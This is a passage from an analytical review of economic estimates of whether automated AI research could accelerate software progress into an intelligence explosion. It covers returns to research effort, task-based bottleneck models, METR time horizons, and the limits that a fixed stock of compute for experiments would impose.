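The table below uses Bloom and colleagues' estimates of *β*, which assume that *λ* is 1. The last column is 1 divided by *β*.

| What improved | Period | Change in research productivity per year | *β* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
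| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Productivity of the US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Sales of listed US companies | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in wheat, even though *β* is more than thirty times as large for wheat. The parameter *β* measures how much productivity falls for a given amount of progress, and chip companies made so much more progress that they used up far more of the easy ideas. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for computing was strong enough to justify the growing research effort despite its falling productivity.

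Chan and colleagues point out that research spending pays for equipment as well as people, so the returns to labour alone would be lower than the *r* of 5 for chips. That figure therefore doesn't show that AI researchers could make chip progress accelerate by thinking alone. Still, the range in the table is wide enough that we can infer very little about takeoff from the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Full automation would make progress accelerate if AI software resembles chips, but progress would slow down quickly if it resembles corn.

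### Estimates for software

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated *r* for several kinds of software in 2024, and Epoch AI published a summary. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill added language models. The research organisation Forethought adjusted the earlier figures to describe AI research after full automation, and Davidson and Houlden (2025) then did the same in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

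| Software | Measure of effort | Central *r* | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program (Stockfish) | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.5 to 1.1 | Epoch AI |
| Image recognition | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Epoch AI |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.6 | – | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.1 | – | Epoch AI |
| Logic problem solvers | Authors | 3.5 | – | Epoch AI |
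| Language models | Papers | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | – | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI software on fixed hardware | Adjusted from other estimates | – | 0.5 to 2 | Forethought |
| AI software on fixed hardware | Adjusted from other estimates | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |

The chess estimate has the best data. Stockfish's developers measure how many rating points each update adds. Erdil and his colleagues converted these points into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain, and measured effort by the number of tests developers ran. The standard error is 0.15, so an *r* of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error above the central estimate. Epoch AI gives this result more weight than the others and calls it weak evidence against an explosion. But a chess program is much narrower than a language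 model, and a test uses computing time as well as a developer's time, so the result doesn't isolate the returns to labour.

For the other fields in the 2024 work, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement over several years. They started with a wide range of plausible values for *λ* and *β*, then narrowed it using this rate and the growth in the number of people publishing papers. With only one observation per field, they couldn't check whether the equation fitted. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but this is weaker evidence than several independent measurements with good data would be.

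Ho and Whitfill used the same method for language models, measuring effort by the number of papers on both language processing and deep learning. Language modeling is the only one of the three fields they studied where the whole 90 percent range lies above 1. The ranges for image recognition and reinforcement learning both extend well below 1, one of them to 0.38.

Ho and Whitfill then tried to measure effort inside OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight because they estimated that it made up 59 to 75 percent of the research budget. With those weights, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year while software efficiency grew threefold, which gives an *r* of about 0.96. The earlier measure of effort gave an *r* clearly above 1 for the same kind of software.

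### Adjusting the estimates for an automated future

None of these figures directly measures the *r* that matters for a software intelligence explosion. Past researchers had more compute every year. Most of the data also describe how little compute developers need to train a model, while the feedback loop depends on how much research the trained model can do. Davidson and Houlden start from the image recognition estimate and correct for these differences one at a time.

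| Adjustment | Reason | *r* afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Efficiency of training image recognition systems | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | Better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | The data omit improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Reduce by a quarter | Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers can no longer find methods that work only at new, larger scales | 1.7 |
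| Subtract 0.5 | Researchers will use up more of the easy ideas before full automation | 1.2 |

The factor of 2 is a compromise between machine learning experiments, which suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. The 9/16 comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every nine months, but OpenAI, which held the level of performance fixed, found a doubling time of 16 months. For the last step, Davidson and Houlden assume that software can become about ten billion times as efficient before reaching its limits, and that *r* falls steadily to zero as it does.

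The final figure is sensitive to each of these judgements. If the second row used the 1.7 from the machine learning experiments instead of 2, the same steps would end at about 1.0, which is the threshold. Davidson and Houlden allow for such errors by using a range from one third of the central estimate to three times that estimate. The resulting distribution gives about a 60 percent chance that *r* is above 1. That seems a fair reflection of how inconclusive the data are, though it is a considered guess and not a measured probability.

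Davidson and Houlden also make an estimate that leaves out gains in capability and counts only reductions in the compute needed to run a model. Training efficiency can rise faster than running efficiency. If a new method halves a model's size without reducing its performance, running it takes half the compute, but training it may take only a quarter, because a smaller model also needs less data under a result from DeepMind. Davidson and Houlden therefore lower the starting figure from 1.4 to about 1, then raise it to between 1 and 2 to include later improvements such as compressing the trained model. But they don't repeat the reductions for fixed hardware and used-up ideas. If those reductions applied in full, this estimate would give an *r* of only 0.3 to 0.6, so the case for acceleration relies heavily on AI becoming more capable.

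Forethought uses similar reasoning but reaches a narrower range. It also considers algorithms outside AI, which typically became about 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems. Programming employment and the number of computer science graduates grew about 7 percent a year, which would put *r* at around 4. The number of graduates is a poor measure of how many people work on a particular algorithm, and Forethought advises being especially cautious about this estimate. After allowing for gains in capability, Forethought's best guess for AI is an *r* of 1 to 4, which it halves to 0.5 to 2 because compute would stay fixed.

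### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculate what the 2025 estimates would imply if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed progress. They average the central values for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, which gives a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software raises the growth rate by 31 percent, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly training efficiency doubles.

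| Doubling | Time it takes | Time since full automation | Software efficiency afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 2× |
| 2nd | 3.4 months | 7.9 months | 4× |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.5 months | 8× |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14 months | 32× |
| 7th | 27 days | 16 months | 128× |
| 9th | 16 days | 17 months | 512× |

After about 17 months, software would be improving more than ten times as fast as at the start. The tenth doubling would come before month 18, bringing the total gain to a thousandfold. The last seven doublings would take about seven months, which is fast enough for a hard takeoff if they cover the gap between human-level and far superhuman AI.

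The example's starting pace may be too slow because it leaves out any immediate jump in speed from a larger AI workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands of people. Davidson and Houlden expect software progress to speed up about eightfold as soon as AI can replace each researcher with 30 equally good ones that each think 30 times as fast. They forecast about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress will happen within one year, and this forecast depends heavily on the initial jump.

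On the other hand, the *λ* of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although researchers in large groups usually duplicate some work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They hope that the ratio *r* is still about right even though the data can't determine its two parts. But the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between *λ* and *β*, as shown in the following table, where every row has the same *r* of 1.39 and the same first doubling of 4.5 months.

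| *λ* | *β* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Progress is ten times as fast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.01 | 24% less | 18 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 0.72 | 18% less | 22 months | 23 months |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 11% less | 28 months | 37 months |

Davidson and Houlden use a central *λ* of 0.6 and halve it to allow for the part of research that depends on compute. With their *r* of 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before, so acceleration barely matters over the first few doublings. The other paper's estimate of *r* is also above 1, but there acceleration greatly speeds up progress within a year and a half.

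### Why the estimates could be wrong

Counts of authors and papers miss ideas that come from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which researchers developed for image recognition and which help information pass through a network with many layers. Counting all image recognition research would fix this but would also add many papers that have nothing to do with language. Leaving out research affects *r* only if that research grew at a different rate from the research that the estimate includes. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has grown more slowly than research inside companies. If so, adding it to the OpenAI figures would lower the estimated growth in effort and raise *r*. One reason they give for not adding it is that academic ideas may often fail at the scale of the largest models.

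The output data have similar problems. The estimates assume that software has improved at a constant rate, but the arrival of reasoning models may have sped it up. If progress did accelerate, the estimates of *r* for recent years are too low.

The growth of compute is probably the most serious difficulty, because compute and the research workforce grew together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Some improvements only work well on large systems. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which greatly improves performance when training uses a lot of compute but helps much less at small scales. If an estimate attributes this gain to researchers alone, its value of *r* will be too high for a world in which compute stands still. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that a University of Chicago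 team found that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to discover and check.

Ho and Whitfill show that, under a simple assumption about how researchers and compute combine, holding compute fixed cuts every estimate of *r* to a third of its value, which puts all the central values below 1. In the example from Chan and colleagues, the same cut would make each doubling take 46 percent longer than the last, and ten doublings would take about 35 years instead of 18 months. The answer therefore depends on how far extra AI researchers can make up for the lack of additional compute, for instance by designing better experiments.

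Training efficiency is also an incomplete measure of software progress. It leaves out better tools and the training that developers do after the main run, so using it may underestimate *r*. It may also overestimate *r*, since needing less compute to train a model doesn't always mean needing less compute to run AI researchers. The derivation above is exact only when software gains let the same chips run more researchers of the same ability. If the gains produce better researchers instead, the calculation depends on how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth, which is why Tadepalli sets a separate condition for each kind of gain. Chan and colleagues assume a simple proportion but call this "potentially questionable". A huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one exceptional one, in which case improvements in ability would be worth more than the proportion implies.

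Finally, the equation may not hold for the amounts of research that full automation would bring. Economists have tested it where effort and results grow by a few percent a year. If an AI company's research workforce suddenly became a thousand times as large, a *λ* of 1.4 would make progress about 16,000 times as fast. Software that had been doubling every 4.5 months would double every 12 minutes, which is less time than many experiments take. A *λ* of 0.6 gives a more plausible 63-fold speed-up, but nobody has observed what happens after a jump of that size. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative equation in which the software's current quality limits how much research effort can be useful at once. This equation avoids such absurdly fast doublings, but Ho and Whitfill note that it is harder to estimate from data.

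### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think that further statistical work on the existing data will add little, and propose experiments instead:

- **Give researchers different amounts of compute at random.** Comparing the improvements they find would show how much a shortage of compute slows them down. In historical data, the teams with the most compute may also have the best researchers.
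- **Test new methods at several scales.** If methods that work in small training runs usually work in large ones too, AI researchers could make progress with cheap experiments.
- **Separate better data from better algorithms.** Researchers could train models with old and new versions of each and compare the results. If most past progress came from better data, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion somewhat less likely, although AI can also help to produce and filter data.

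Only a few companies can afford the second experiment, which requires checking a method at the scale of the largest models. Those companies also hold the most useful records. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring the companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Economists could then estimate *r* from the companies' own research instead of inferring it from the number of papers other people publish.

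## Cheaper AI researchers and more able ones

Better software can let the same chips run more AI researchers, and it can also produce AI researchers that can do things no earlier AI could. The estimates of *r* in the last section use a single number, *A*, for software, as if every improvement were of the first kind.

Tadepalli objects to the single number, citing the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If only the total amount of research labour mattered, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to a huge number of copies of a mediocre AI. Ord has a similar complaint about models in which *A* measures only efficiency. He thinks they describe an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", but not the intelligence explosion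 itself.

### Research as a set of tasks

Tadepalli's model, from October 2026, treats AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. The model holds fixed the number of people and the stock of chips that run AI researchers.

The tasks are complements, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing too little of another. A company that writes ten times as much code doesn't get ten times as much research done if nobody has time to decide which experiments to run. A number *σ* between 0 and 1 measures how easily one task can replace another. At 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions. Tadepalli sets *σ* to 0.61.

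Research output then has two ceilings. Let *L* be the human labour and *X* the AI labour, measured in human researchers. Output can't exceed the total labour:

research output ≤ *L* + *X*

The tasks that only people can do set another ceiling, where *α* is capability:

research output ≤ *L* × (1 − *α*)^(−1/(1−*σ*))

Even if AI did its tasks instantly and for free, people would still have to do theirs, though they could concentrate on them. The table below uses Tadepalli's full formula, with *σ* at 0.61, to show research output as a multiple of what the people would achieve without AI.

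| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10× human labour | 100× | 1,000× | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, extra AI labour soon adds little. Increasing it from 10 to 1,000 times the human labour raises output only from 4.3 to 5.8. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the activities that improve slowest limit overall growth. Human code review became this kind of bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

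When AI labour is ten times human labour and capability is 90 percent, output already equals the total labour available, 11 times the human labour. Raising capability to 99 percent also adds nothing, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks.

In Thorstad's argument about slow steps, a tenth of the process can't speed up, which limits the whole to a tenfold gain. This is the case where *σ* is 0 and AI can do 90 percent of the tasks. If *σ* is instead 0.61, a value Tadepalli took from an Epoch AI model of how automation affects the economy, the limit rises to a 366-fold gain. The limit therefore depends heavily on *σ*, which nobody has measured for AI research.

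Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar bottleneck inside the software. Suppose training involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Training can then become at most twice as efficient, however much that process improves. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, a pattern they call a "growth spurt".

### Why both have to improve fast enough

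In Tadepalli's model, AI efficiency and capability both depend on *A*, the general level of AI technology. Efficiency rises as *A*^*η*, and the share of tasks that only people can do falls as *A*^(−*μ*). The ceiling from total labour therefore rises roughly as *A*^*η*, and the ceiling from human tasks rises as *A*^(*μ*/(1−*σ*)).

In the long run, research output grows only as fast as the slower of the two. If this output takes the place of research effort in the growth equation, progress accelerates only when *λ* times the smaller exponent is greater than *β*. So both of these conditions have to hold:

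efficiency returns = *λη*/*β* > 1

capability returns = *λμ*/((1−*σ*)*β*) > 1

Efficiency returns are the familiar *r*, applied to the compute needed to run AI. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling set by human tasks doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Returns above 1 in one can't make up for returns below 1 in the other. If efficiency returns were 5 and capability returns were 0.8, the work left to people would increasingly hold research back, and growth would eventually slow.

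Forethought and most other modellers start from AI that already does all the research, so they don't need the capability condition. In Tadepalli's model, the human share of research shrinks towards zero without reaching it, and an explosion is still possible if the share shrinks fast enough. Researchers can therefore look for signs of an explosion before full automation.

### From task lengths to a share of research

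Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every research task that would take a skilled person less time than the AI's time horizon, and no task that would take longer. The share of research that AI can do is then the share of people's working hours spent on tasks shorter than the horizon.

To find how hours divide among tasks, he uses 96 of METR's test tasks, for which METR timed skilled people. In an eight-hour task that Understanding AI describes, a programmer has to speed up a tool for testing stock trades by writing custom code for graphics chips, without breaking any of its functions. Tasks longer than four hours take up 74 percent of the total hours. Beyond that length, Tadepalli fits a curve, where *h* is the time horizon in hours:

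share that only people can do = 0.74 × (*h*/4)^(−1.31)

Each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining work. Humans still do 74 percent of the work at a horizon of four hours, 30 percent at eight and 12 percent at sixteen. Tadepalli attributes only 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to larger training runs, which would stop growing if the stock of chips were fixed.

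The assumption of a sharp cutoff conflicts with METR's own results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeds at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest. AI therefore still fails at some short tasks, and those could be the ones that hold research back. METR also found that AI does worse on messy tasks than on the clean, automatically scored ones in its tests. METR measures task length by timing people with little background in the project, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a day of an experienced researcher's work.

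There are few data on long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks take more than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5. METR expects 31 tasks in its collection to take at least eight hours, but it has measured times for only five of them. METR also chose its tasks partly because it could score them, so the mix of lengths may not resemble that of real research. If Tadepalli fits the curve from one hour upward instead of from four hours, the exponent drops from 1.31 to 0.52, and each doubling of the horizon automates only 30 percent of the remaining work.

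Anthropic has measured the automated share more directly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes how much AI research AI performs as one of three measures. Tadepalli explains that the company sorted its model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that, by this measure, Claude led about a quarter of the work.

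On Tadepalli's curve, the automated share is 26 percent at a time horizon of four hours and 88 percent at 16 hours. The best models are probably well past four hours. When METR added its measurement of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tests were unreliable above 16 hours.

Part of the gap may come from definitions, since a company might not let AI lead every task the AI can do. But people also supervise much of the work that AI does. In an earlier Anthropic staff survey, employees reported using Claude in 60 percent of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" 0 to 20 percent of it.

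The mismatch doesn't refute the calibration, because the calibration uses only how fast the human share shrinks, not its current size. That speed can also be tested. If Claude's 26 percent lies on the curve, one more doubling of the horizon should raise it to about 70 percent. A much smaller rise would suggest that Tadepalli's capability returns are too high.

### The results

Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year. He measures research effort by the staff of leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. By these figures, efficiency doubles 1.07 times for each doubling of research effort. He then varies all six of the model's inputs at random, 200,000 times.

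| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 percent of the draws. In 37 percent, capability improved fast enough for an explosion but efficiency didn't. Only 7 percent had fast enough efficiency gains but not capability gains.

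The capability result holds despite some of the problems with task lengths. Capability returns are still about 1.4 with the lower exponent of 0.52, or if *σ* is 0 and everything else stays at its central value. With both changes, they fall to about 0.5, and the human tasks become the tighter limit.

The efficiency result barely holds. Tadepalli gives half the weight to Gundlach and colleagues' price-based estimate of 3.2-fold progress a year on a science test (90 percent interval 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold). He divides the other half among three estimates based on training, one of which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale and puts progress at about 9 percent a year. The price estimate alone would give efficiency returns of 1.36. The combined estimate would give 0.8 if research effort also included the compute for experiments.

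The 49 percent is therefore the share of draws that pass both tests when the inputs come from ranges Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. Other reasonable choices would give different shares. By a rough calculation, using only the price estimate would raise the share of draws with efficiency returns above 1 from 56 percent to about three quarters. The 49 percent also rests on the assumption that the model is right, and on data from a period when compute was growing and people did most of the research. Tadepalli says such data can't support a precise probability.

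The simulation is more useful for identifying what to measure. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs would remove 24 percent.

An explosion in this model could also be too slow for a hard takeoff. With efficiency returns of 1.07, each doubling of efficiency would eventually take about 4 percent less time than the last, even with *λ* at 1, the highest value the model allows. If the first doubling took nine months, as Tadepalli's growth rate implies, ten would take a little over six years, compared with seven and a half without any acceleration. This calculation leaves out any jump in the pace of research as AI takes over more tasks. A hard takeoff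 would need either a large jump of that kind or returns well above the central estimate.

### A more able designer on the same chips

Good's argument relies on each machine being a better designer than the last. In Tadepalli's model, a more able designer is not enough on a fixed stock of chips unless it also does more work per chip. Suppose AI labour is ten times human labour, and a new AI can do 99 percent of research tasks where the previous one could do 90 percent. Research output stays at 11 times the human level. If the new AI also does ten times as much work per chip, output rises to 101 times the human level. The same gain in efficiency without the new abilities would raise it to 68 times.

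The conclusion depends on an unusual definition of ability. In the model, an AI that does an old task better counts as more efficient, and only an AI that can do a new task counts as more capable. A designer twice as good at everything it already does is therefore worth two of its predecessors, even if it costs as much to run. Good's machines could improve in this way. The model rules out an explosion in which AI keeps learning new tasks but never gets more useful work out of each chip.

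This definition also brings back the problem of the first-year students within each task, because it implies that enough poor judges of research directions could replace one excellent judge. Tadepalli considers this easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. That is probably true of routine coding, but good judgement may be valuable because it produces ideas that no number of poor judges would have. He acknowledges that his model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, which other forecasts emphasise.

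The model may also overstate the benefit of more capable AI, because it assumes that AI needs no more compute for a newly automated task than for an old one. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the best available model on a benchmark rose between 3- and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. If AI's newest abilities always take a lot of compute at first, a company with a fixed number of chips could run only a few copies of its best AI designer until it found a way to get the same performance with less compute.

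Cunningham and colleagues compare making AI researchers more capable with running more of them. On the estimates they cite, using an AI that scores one point higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index is equivalent to running about 16 to 35 percent more copies of the old one. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent.

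They estimate that the actual gain is about 9 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The best models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true gain may be smaller. On this evidence, the loop is still too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

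This doesn't contradict Tadepalli's results, because his conditions concern long-run growth once AI does nearly all the research, while the 9 percent figure comes from a period when people still did most of it. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the gain from better AI also depends on the share of the research budget spent on running it. Even at the top of their range for the exchange rate, that share would have to be about half for the gain to reach 15 percent. They found no public data on the share.

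### Other limits

Even if both conditions hold, the resulting progress could be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research. AI might improve quickly at optimising code and other work that a computer can check, but slowly at work that is hard to score or depends on scarce data. Whether that would count as a hard takeoff depends on how much of the progress carries over to other abilities.

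Tadepalli's model covers only research labour. It leaves out the compute used to train new models or test ideas, and he names experiments as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

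## Whether software can keep improving on a fixed stock of chips

Researchers can't know whether a new way to train AI is better until they train a model with it, which takes chips. If a company with 2,000 researchers added 2 million AI researchers but no chips for experiments, each researcher would have about a thousandth as much computing power as before, and most would soon be waiting to run experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this as one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion, because beyond some point progress might not speed up without more compute.

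The way AI companies use their chips supports the objection. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs 10 percent. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. Companies probably wouldn't use so much compute on experiments if their researchers could learn the same things by thinking harder.

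AIs that do research also need chips to run on, and when the stock is fixed, a chip running one of them can't run an experiment at the same time. OpenAI has already shifted some of its research compute to running AI. In July 2026 it reported that the share used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips by planning their tests more carefully or trying ideas on smaller models. The dispute is about how much of the shortage these methods can offset.

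### A hundred times the researchers on the same chips

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, to measure how easily one input can replace another. In Tadepalli's model the inputs were different research tasks, but here they are research labour and the compute for experiments. Suppose compute becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to labour. If companies respond by using about 20 percent more compute per researcher, *σ* is 2, and if they use about 5 percent more, *σ* is 0.5.

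The standard formula for combining the two inputs is:

research effort = (*γ* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*) × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

*K* is compute for experiments and *L* is research labour, both measured as multiples of their present levels. The weight *γ* is compute's share of the research budget, if companies divide their budgets efficiently. When *σ* is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1−*γ*). The table below shows research effort as a multiple of today's, with compute held at its present level and the two inputs weighted equally.

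| *σ* | 100× the labour | 10,000× the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 11 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |
| Infinite (fully interchangeable) | 51 | 5,001 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort, however many researchers are added. At an elasticity of 0.5, multiplying labour by 100 achieves almost all of the possible gain. At 1 there is no limit, but multiplying labour by 100 multiplies research effort by only 10.

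In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu work out when software progress would accelerate on fixed hardware. In terms of the returns to research effort, *r*, their conditions are:

- **If *σ* is above 1,** *r* has to be above 1, as it would if research needed no compute.
- **If *σ* is 1,** *r* has to be above 1/(1 − *γ*). That is 2 if the inputs have equal weight, and 3 if compute has two thirds of the weight.
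- **If *σ* is below 1,** progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible. If it held, a constant number of human researchers would be enough to set off an explosion.

These conditions are for sustained acceleration, but a hard takeoff might need only a burst. If software efficiency now triples each year, a thousandfold gain within a year on fixed chips would require software progress about six times as fast as today's. If doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress, and ideas don't get harder to find, the ceiling on research effort is six times today's level when *σ* is about 0.73, or about 0.82 if compute has two thirds of the weight. Ideas do get harder to find, so in practice *σ* would have to be somewhat higher. A *σ* of 0.5 would therefore rule out a hard takeoff through software alone,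 but a *σ* of 0.9 might not.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper. They had 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from the business database PitchBook, and wages from financial statements, job advertisements and salary websites. They priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using at the time.

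Their baseline model compares compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute, and gives a *σ* of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). On this estimate, labour can easily replace compute, and a software intelligence explosion depends only on whether *r* is above 1.

The other model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. The relevant input is then the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. With this change, the estimate of *σ* falls to −0.10. A negative *σ* makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a *σ* of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

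An invented example shows how the same history can lead to both answers. Suppose that compute falls to a tenth of its old price while wages stay the same, and that a company responds by using 100 times as much compute per researcher. Measured in raw compute, the response is more than proportional, and *σ* is 2. But suppose the company's largest training run has also become 100 times as big. Each near-frontier experiment then takes 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much as before. If the company still runs as many of these experiments per researcher, it apparently had no way to replace them with labour, and *σ* measured in experiments is 0.

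Neither estimate is reliable. If the baseline model were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change its result, but it lowers the estimate of *σ* from 2.58 to about zero. Companies may also have bought more compute for reasons unrelated to its price, such as investors' enthusiasm for larger models. In that case, the baseline model would count that growth as substitution, and its estimate of *σ* would be too high.

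The frontier-experiments model has a worse data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies that research compute was nine times training compute, not a third of it, though the two sources may define research compute differently. A constant error would not affect *σ*, because the calculation uses only changes over time. But when sources disagree this much about one year, there is little reason to trust that the ratio stayed the same for a decade.

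Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, which seems right. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an inexpensive way to get better evidence: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone brought almost as much progress as doubling both, compute would not be the main constraint at present. Managers' guesses would be less informative about the effect of having a thousand times the researchers.

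### Improvements that need large training runs

Even if researchers could test every idea with little compute, some ideas might not help much without more chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and a different group of colleagues found that the rate of algorithmic progress depends on scale. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the paper puts progress in pretraining, the long first stage of training, at about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. The transformer is a leading example of an advance that helps more at larger scale.

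At the large-scale rate of 2.5-fold a year, pretraining progress takes about seven and a half years to produce a thousandfold gain. At the small-scale rate of 1.5-fold, it takes about 17 years, which is only slightly faster than Moore's law. If research effort has tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, these rates imply an *r* of about 0.83 at large scale and 0.37 at small scale. Both values would be higher if they included improvements made after pretraining.

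The difference matters because most estimates of software progress assume that better algorithms and more compute simply multiply each other. A method that doubles efficiency would then be just as useful on a small computer as in a huge data centre. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case in which an algorithmic improvement helps only if there is enough compute to use it:

capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

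*A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. The table below compares this formula with the usual one.

| Algorithms (*A*) | Training compute (*T*) | Capability if *A* and *T* multiply | Capability if algorithms need scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

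The two formulas agree as long as compute keeps up with the algorithms, so they are hard to tell apart using data from a period when compute grew rapidly. They differ in the third row, where the algorithms improve tenfold on the same chips. Under the second formula, that improvement adds nothing until compute grows too, so a million AI researchers could make many discoveries on the same chips without producing better AI.

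Real algorithms probably fall between the two formulas. Today's stock of chips is very large by past standards, so developers with a fixed stock could still use improvements that work at today's scale. They would lose only the gains that come from moving to a larger scale each year. A company that stopped adding chips now would therefore probably see its software improve at a rate between 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold.

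Cunningham and colleagues also offer the reply that developers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected to have more compute every year. They had little reason to look for methods that would help only on computers they didn't own, or for ways to keep improving small runs. If the stock of chips stopped growing, AI researchers would have a strong reason to look for improvements that work on existing chips, as academic groups with little compute already do to some extent.

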